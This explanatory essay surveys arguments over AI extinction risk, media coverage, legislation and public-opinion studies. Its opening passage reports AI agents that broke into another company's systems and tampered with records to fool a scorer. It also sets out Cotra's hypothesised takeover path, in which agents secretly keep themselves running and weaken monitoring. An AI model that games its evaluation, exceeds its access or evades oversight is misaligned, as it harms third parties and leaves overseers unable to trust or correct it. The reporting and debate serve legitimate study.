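The break-in was not a loss of control in the Singapore researchers' sense, because OpenAI was able to regain control. After an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, the staff began stopping the test runs, and the company later deactivated the main model. The agents also did not seem to be plotting against people. Much of their research into tampering with records was aimed at fooling the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong post of the investigation. The agents were also working under reduced safeguards and with far more computing effort than OpenAI's products allow, so the episode is weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way.

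The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. There was too much material for people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them out.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The essay describes a path to takeover that begins with agents secretly keeping themselves running inside an AI company. They weaken its monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. The company hands over more and more of its work to them, until they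 control how it develops AI. By then governments and armies may depend on these systems too, so the agents could seize power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps would take longer, and each would require people to keep handing over work without noticing what was wrong. Nobody has a way to measure progress towards a takeover, so her 50 per cent is an impression. She observes, more usefully, that these agents hardly tried to hide from people, and could have tried much harder if people had been the ones they wanted to fool. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot".

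### Why catastrophe might come first

Because a plausible route to disaster doesn't settle what to work on first, advocates of the existential-risk framing add that extinction is permanent. A court can compensate a woman the police wrongly jailed, even if inadequately, and a country can recover from mass unemployment, but extinction would leave nobody to repair the damage and would prevent everything later generations might have done.

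People usually make dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. Airlines have checklists because investigators recorded the mistakes of earlier crews. Nobody could investigate an extinction, so any protection against it has to work before the event. People can learn from smaller incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, but only if the dangerous systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones.

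The risk also depends mostly on a few developers, so careful use of AI by everyone else does little to reduce it. Skill may even make misuse worse, since a would-be poisoner who is good with AI is more dangerous than one who isn't. The one exception is that people who are harder to fool would offer some protection against a system that needed human help and tried to manipulate people into giving it.

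The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency department, for example, investigates many harmless chest pains because missing a heart attack is so much worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court does the reverse, and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both places, who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Price therefore thinks that people who want to set aside warnings of extinction carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who take them seriously.

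Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that risk is around one in ten million per flight.

This is a good argument for studying the risk, but it does not show that the risk should come first. Price himself wants people to work on short-term and long-term risks together. Ranking them also requires knowing what work on each would achieve.

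### A worked example

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. All the numbers here are invented. An AI harm kills 10,000 people a year, and Programme A would cut those deaths by 5 per cent for ten years, saving 500 lives a year, or 5,000 in total.

Programme B addresses a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people during the same ten years, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The programme cuts that chance by only a thousandth of its value, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent, but this still saves 80,000 expected lives, sixteen times as many as Programme A.

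Now suppose the chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent, and Programme B can cut it by only a ten-thousandth of its value. The expected deaths are 800,000, and Programme B saves 80 lives in expectation. Programme A saves more than sixty times as many.

The table shows the expected lives that Programme B saves under these and other assumptions. The figure to beat is 5,000.

| Chance of extinction | Cut by a thousandth | Cut by a ten-thousandth | Cut by a hundred-thousandth |
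|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 0.01% | 800 | 80 | 8 |

Changing either the probability of catastrophe or the share of the risk that Programme B removes can reverse the ranking. Someone who is sure that the probability is 1 per cent should still choose Programme A if Programme B removes less than one part in 16,000 of the risk. If the probability is 0.01 per cent, Programme B has to remove at least one part in 160 to do as well as Programme A. The share of a problem that a programme can remove is called the problem's tractability, and it matters exactly as much as the probability here because the two are multiplied.

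Public argument about AI is mostly about the probability of catastrophe. Tractability gets less attention and may be harder to estimate. Officials can count deaths to see whether Programme A is working, but nobody can directly observe a fall in risk from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. Programme B might even increase the risk, for example if its research also helped developers build more powerful systems. However, the example counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would make Programme B's estimated benefit far larger, provided the programme does reduce the risk.

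### Guesses and tiny probabilities

One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Price replies that this is normal when a decision can't wait. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

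The engineers were worth listening to whichever number was right. But the two numbers differ by a factor of a thousand, and in the worked example a hundredfold change in the probability reverses the ranking. Guesses this rough can justify an investigation, but not a confident claim that extinction should come before everything else.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers that followed the 2023 extinction statement, compares the priority argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation ends all debate about priorities. The researchers point out that societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also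 end humanity, because such strikes are so improbable.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't apply to the worked example, where the loss is a finite 8 billion lives and Programme A can win. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Evan Hubinger, for example, puts the probability at more than 10 per cent within a decade. But the people who publish such estimates are often those who are most worried, and Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, while nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

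### Whether present systems could get there

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more technical objection in September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees warned of extinction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He says larger language models "won't be nearly enough" and that superintelligence, if possible, is still many technical innovations away. AI companies reply that their models will find these innovations themselves. Newport calls this reply a new version of an old futurist trope that lets people discuss science fiction without going into technical details.

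Newport is right that "the AI will work it out" is not a design. But earlier predictions like his have held up poorly. In July 2025 Brookings called superintelligence remote, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. Agents now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. Brookings also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning a system that matches human abilities. Those researchers may still be right, since developers have not relied on scaling alone. But progress has been so fast that confidence in a distant limit needs better support than Newport gives it.

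His conclusion also doesn't follow from his premises. If nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, nobody knows that these companies can't build it. And Cotra's path starts with agents somewhat more capable and much more secretive than those that attacked Hugging Face, not with a superintelligence.

Newport attributes that attack to negligence. He compares it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". OpenAI did run very persistent agents with weak monitoring, so the facts fit his explanation as well as they fit Cotra's. But negligence by developers is one way loss of control could happen. Like the people he mocks, Newport wants outsiders to intervene, because he thinks the companies' belief in superintelligence makes them unable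 to reform themselves.

### Whether extinction is plausible

Even if superintelligence is possible, Richards and colleagues think it is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Greater intelligence isn't the deciding factor. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped cause a mass extinction of animals, even though the animals were more intelligent.

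They argue that AI fits none of these patterns. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and keep its suppliers alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, which would take a long time to achieve. Each major step towards that would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

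AI systems' dependence on human workers is a strong argument against scenarios in which a machine kills everyone next year, because killing the workers it needs would be self-defeating. But this protects people only while the dependence lasts, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate the work that sustains AI systems. A system that could plan ahead might cooperate until it no longer needed anybody. The argument also doesn't apply to misuse, because a terrorist who releases a disease doesn't care whether the data centres keep running.

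Someone also has to recognise the checkpoints. At OpenAI, a single firm with direct access to the evidence, staff saw an early sign in May, but agents still broke into another company's systems in July. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues have in mind would involve many companies and governments over many years, and each step towards automation would probably look profitable and harmless at the time.

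They also ask why, if the danger is so plausible, people don't stop all AI research. They suspect that most AI researchers would reject that conclusion, and infer that these researchers don't really believe the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares do accept a version of the conclusion, since they want an international halt to work towards superintelligence. Others who believe the premise may keep working because they think a rival would build the same thing less carefully, so the fact that someone works on AI is poor evidence of how dangerous they think it is.

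Richards and colleagues do not want research on extinction to end, and they say some of it would help soon, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems. They object to making extinction a global priority, because governments can pass only so many laws and people can attend to only so many dangers. They fear that rules designed for a hypothetical superintelligence would do little for people whom AI is already harming.

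## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Richards and colleagues objected to making extinction a global priority partly because laws and attention are limited. This is the simplest form of the distraction argument. Both Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who is sharply critical of the industry, and Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, have used it.

The best-known statement of the view that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is probably a June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, published about a month after the Center for AI Safety's statement. It was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors thought talk of doomsday fed a race between nations to develop AI, which brought companies investment and weakened calls for regulation.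 The editors also thought it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder case in *Wharton's Mollick*, a November 2026 interview for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said, but he feared that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers do more, rather than to replace them, and he thought nobody would discuss this if the panic focused on "it's going to kill us all".

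The Nature editors called warnings of extinction "fearmongering". In *Nature and the Machines*, Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) replied that the journal could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss the risk. They also accused such critics of assuming, "absurdly", that people can't worry about two things at once. This is a fair reply to the headline, but it doesn't answer Mollick, who worries about both. Even if people can worry about both, an evening news programme can open with only one story.

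Timing may matter too. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, observed that the executives issued their warnings in September 2026 just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She considered this suspicious, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a campaign that is gaining support loses time if a sudden alarm interrupts it.

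### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from newspapers and blogs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their laws on future AI.
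2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

They doubt every part of the first premise. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the fear and the rise in funding for generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. AI executives have a prominent voice in policy, but so did executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who typically used it to play risks down. Companies accused of steering debate towards the future also respond to present problems. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called his own image generator's biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians were still dealing with present harms too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content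 in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They also doubt the second premise. Attention and money are not always zero-sum, and extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might matter a great deal for fairness but do nothing to prevent a takeover. They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported".

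One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. Readers can check the reasoning, though, and much of it holds up. But the reconstruction makes the argument too easy to defeat, because a critic could give up the claims about investment, executives and companies, keep the claim about politicians, and still have a case. It also leaves out Mollick's mechanism, in which one subject can crowd out another whether or not it affects hype or self-regulation. Newsom's deepfake bills show that present harms received some attention in 2024, but not how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

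### Three experiments

An experiment can make that comparison because researchers can choose who hears about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't change them to fit the results.

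The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings in the style of the New York Times.

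Participants then rated the outcomes that AI might bring. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem, or to be able to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

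The table shows the difference the headlines about existential risk made, compared with no headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, a few of which would otherwise have fallen below 0.05 by chance.

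| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
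| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not make them think AI was less capable of immediate harm or that such harm was less likely. In the June experiment, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

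One result fits the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction, since bias and lost jobs might well look smaller beside it. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the conventional threshold. But the June experiment was larger and found ratings 0.11 points higher. A rough calculation from the published P value puts the true effect in June somewhere between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May would probably have shown up. However, the June participants were all American, so if the fall in May came mostly from the British half of the sample, nobody has tried to repeat it.

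Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate harms, although they were supposed to assume that each had happened. Perhaps they rated both so high that the scale left no room for a difference, or perhaps they did not really imagine the end of humanity. In either case, the impact scale may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss of perspective.

Even a perfect scale would not settle Mollick's complaint, because participants could rate both extinction and job losses 9 out of 10 without having to choose between them. They also read five headlines once, whereas a member of Congress in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring" at the expense of present ones. The experiments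 support that limited claim. Front pages, parliamentary time and budgets are limited, unlike ratings, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere.

### What the news covers

Extinction does not appear to have taken over the news after 2023. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to sort the harms they described. An article could count in more than one category. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9 per cent covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

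The researchers checked the model's sorting against their own labels for 1,060 harms and found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. If the press were obsessed with extinction, errors on that scale would be very unlikely to hide it. A critic might make a stronger case by pointing to environmental damage, which appeared in 1.86 per cent of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk.

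The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The least covered category was over-reliance, unsafe use and the loss of human agency, which featured in 9.3 per cent of articles. Economic and environmental harms featured in between a quarter and almost half, depending on the country. So the press gave little coverage to the main worry of people who see the problem as public understanding and skills. Talk of extinction is unlikely to be the reason, since it was also a minor subject. Lost jobs, fake videos and biased software were much stronger competitors for coverage.

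In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three high-profile American daily newspapers also emphasised AI's everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

These proportions describe what the press covered, but whether talk of extinction distracted it depends on how coverage changed over time. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, and the total for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded that for all of 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories about AI going wrong, so journalists did not stop covering present harms after the warnings of 2023. They also had more to cover, because more people were using AI.

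The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a similar monitor, finds that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Suppose a newspaper runs 400 articles on AI one year, 40 of them about harms, and 1,000 the next year, 80 of them about harms. Coverage of harms has doubled, but its share has dropped from 10 per cent to 8. Someone who reads every article will learn about more harms than before, but someone who reads only a few is less likely to come across one. A falling share doesn't show that talk of extinction is the cause, since articles about product launches and share prices also lower it. Present harms also compete with each other for attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes, some of which became more prominent over time while others became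 less so.

Search data give some indication of what the public, rather than editors, paid attention to. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google data in which interest in AI ethics and most related subjects grew or held steady after the warnings of spring 2023. The analysis also used a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, allowing for interest in AI generally. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, a small effect but statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates deserve little weight because the model assumes that no unmeasured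 event, such as a televised hearing in Congress, affected interest in both subjects at once.

Nearly all of this evidence predates September 2026, when extinction became a top news story. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, complained on a conservative media-watch site that two of the three big American networks had opened their evening programmes with fears of an AI apocalypse. Only one story can lead a programme, so competition for that slot is close to zero-sum. Mollick may be right about the autumn of 2026 even if the Nature editors were wrong about 2023. To find out, researchers would need to count stories about present harms in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation.

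### Laws, summits and money

Laws are in one respect a better test than headlines, because legislators have to spend time on a law to pass it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 American state bills that could affect private companies. Twenty had become law or passed the legislature when the report came out, and their most common subjects were health care, chatbots and support for innovation. California and New York also revived bills on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and enacted them in 2025. One of Swoboda and colleagues' examples is therefore out of date, since California legislated on catastrophic risk a year after Newsom's veto. California also acted on present harms by passing a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance.

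The pattern continued into 2026. By 1 July, states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Fourteen of these dealt with companion chatbots, and at least six limited how health insurers use AI. Illinois was the only state close to enacting a safety law for the most powerful models. Counting laws is a rough measure, since one difficult law can take more work than ten easy ones, but these counts give little sign that legislatures have neglected present harms.

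The one striking loss was in broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, where Brennen describes a "near total collapse". This is the harm that critics of extinction talk most often say is being neglected. Colorado passed the leading law of this kind in 2024 and drastically cut it back in 2026. Pressure from Washington is a likelier cause than talk of extinction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome, while indicating that laws on child safety and data centres could stand. His administration has also opposed state laws on the most powerful models, so both camps lost ground to the same opponent. Most state legislatures had adjourned by July, so the alarm in September came too late to affect these figures.

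National policy in 2023 offers evidence for both sides. President Biden's order on AI, issued in October, five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues treat it as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract from present harms, though Trump has since rescinded it. At Britain's international summit on AI safety that November, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

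The summit is the best example of distraction from that year, because a two-day meeting has limited time. But Britain might not have held a summit on AI at all without the fear of catastrophe. If so, the roundtable on rights gave present harms an hour of discussion they would not otherwise have had. The agendas of later summits were considerably different.

Charitable money is easier to track than ministers' time, and funding for work on present harms did not collapse immediately after the warnings about extinction in spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies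 promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the August awards may reflect priorities from before the spring.

### Do worries about AI reinforce each other?

Some people who fear extinction go further and claim that worries about AI usually strengthen one another. They think that someone who learns of a new way AI could go wrong becomes more willing to believe in the others.

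In the table above, six of the seven results about immediate harms went up after people read about existential risk. But only one of the six, from the February experiment, remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, and some of the results come from the same participants. Hoes and Gilardi's findings therefore support reinforcement slightly more than distraction, but don't strongly support either. Citing them as proof that fear of extinction makes people care more about bias would overstate the evidence.

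Individual opinion is also only part of the claim. When the experiments came out, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about AI hype, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and what he had seen in politics supported his new view. He thought that since Biden's order, safety and ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

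One worry about AI can sometimes damage another. Some of those who fear extinction complain that the Trump administration now distrusts the word "safety" because it associates the word with campaigns against bias. If they are right, their own complaint counts against the general claim. News coverage makes this plausible. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination by AI more often than left-leaning ones, but focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets raised concerns about chatbots skewed against conservatives and about Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets raised concerns about mortgage software that turned away applicants of colour. A politician who thinks one of these complaints is nonsense may well trust its supporters less when they bring up bioweapons.

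Whether warnings about one AI danger add to concern about others seems to depend on the audience. A listener with no settled view may take each new danger as a reason to worry about AI in general, but an opponent can use the least convincing one to dismiss the rest.

### When losing attention is a mistake

Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" assumes that it deserves less attention than present harms. If the chance of extinction within a decade were above 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger believes, it would be sensible to move attention to it from biased hiring software, however unfair to the people the software rejects. If the chance were negligible, attention to extinction would be wasted even if it took none away from present harms. The Nature editors' argument therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is, which we can't learn by counting headlines or laws.

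Mollick can avoid this problem because his argument depends on the value of a little more attention. The first serious report on extinction may do a lot of good, but by the two-hundredth most readers already know what it contains, while a first report on some neglected harm might still change a policy. By November 2026, extinction had been in the headlines for two months. When Mills asked what story journalists were missing, Mollick said he would love to see them investigate what was happening inside companies. He was "shocked" by how rarely he heard from the workers and managers who were using AI.

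## Does knowing more about AI make people worry, or act?

Mollick's wish for better reporting rests on a hope shared by both sides of this debate, that people who knew more about AI would worry about the right things. The sides disagree about what those are. In *VET* (Morris, 2026), Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argues that stories of AI doom may lead the public to overestimate the likelihood of very improbable events. She counts such stories among the exaggerations that hinder AI literacy. By contrast, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field suggests that some AI experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it, rather than because they reject its premises.

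So Morris expects better-informed people to worry less about extinction, and Field expects them to worry more. Knowledge may also have little effect on how much people worry.

### The deficit model

Both expectations resemble what science communication researchers call the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack information and will agree once they get it. This sometimes happens, as when a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold stops asking after a doctor explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

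If the deficit model were right in general, people who know more science should view it more favourably. The sociologist Nick Allum and his co-authors tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), a meta-analysis of 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts did have more favourable attitudes to science, but the correlation was small. It varied little between cultures and somewhat more between fields of science. Knowledge is therefore related to attitudes, contrary to what some critics of the deficit model say, but it explains very little of why people disagree.

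In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan of Yale and his colleagues tested about 1,500 Americans on science and arithmetic and asked them how serious a risk climate change was. On average, people who scored higher were slightly less worried. But worry rose with the score among people with egalitarian and communal values and fell among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores.

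Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but may lose that person friends. It therefore makes sense for people to hold their group's opinion, and those who are good with evidence are better at defending it.

Opinion on AI may be going the same way. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. The groups drew apart over three years in which everyone heard far more about AI. Kahan's theory predicts that the best-informed liberals and conservatives are the furthest apart, but these figures do not show whether they are.

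The deficit model is also harder to apply to AI because it depends on experts agreeing about what the public should learn. Most climate scientists give the public the same basic message, but computer scientists disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

### What the experts had read

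Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to cluster. People who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

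The clusters are tendencies, and many people did not fit them. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and Bruce Schneier held a similar position when he signed the extinction statement.

Field also asked how well participants knew some concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence (the idea behind the paper-clip story) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

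The paper is inconsistent about how many experts knew of instrumental convergence. In the abstract, 21 per cent "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The detailed results are more credible because they break down the answers people gave, so 63 per cent is the figure to use for those who were unfamiliar with it.

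Many experts didn't know the term, but they wouldn't necessarily worry more if they did. The correlation between knowing it and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for around 5 per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in people's answers. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, which somewhat overstates it.

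The vocabulary test also favours people who are already worried, because worried people coined these terms and other worried people read about them. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but few believe in it because they learned the term. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of participants expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them couldn't have named the theory that predicts it. Testing other terms would have changed the result. The participants who worried most knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that fear comes from not knowing how AI works.

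Nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of the sample. Their published average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so seven of them probably rated the statements. As their jobs would suggest, they knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than anyone else, so they may account for part of the correlation in the whole sample.

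The survey directly tested whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or technology in general, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been chance, and the warnings had little more effect than the magazine article. Five minutes of reading can make up for little of what someone has missed over years, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Still, if experts were calm mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the test should have shown some sign of it.

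### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure had more effect on a different audience. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard. Nate Soares spent 13 minutes presenting the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), so Soares helped study the effect of his own talk.

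In the main question, people chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Because the answers were ranges, the median could only stay the same or jump to another range, and a few people changing their answers could make it jump. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after the talk.

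Those who did move were mostly new to the subject:

| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts were self-described, and the 20 per cent who went down were only two people, so this result doesn't show that experts see flaws in the argument.

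The estimates people gave before the talk are more informative. Those who had heard a great deal about the argument gave much the same estimates as those who had heard little. If hearing the argument raised people's estimates and kept them up, those who had heard the most should have started with higher ones. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps people who keep reading also find the counterarguments. The newcomers may also have wanted to please the speaker when they answered the question again, since they had just heard him argue that everyone would die. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have played a part. They collected the second set of answers at the end of the event and did not follow up with anyone, so nobody knows what the newcomers thought later.

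After about an hour, confidence among people who had known only a little rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. This is slightly worrying for anyone who hopes public education will make people better judges of AI, because people can't properly check an argument in an hour, even if it sounds good.

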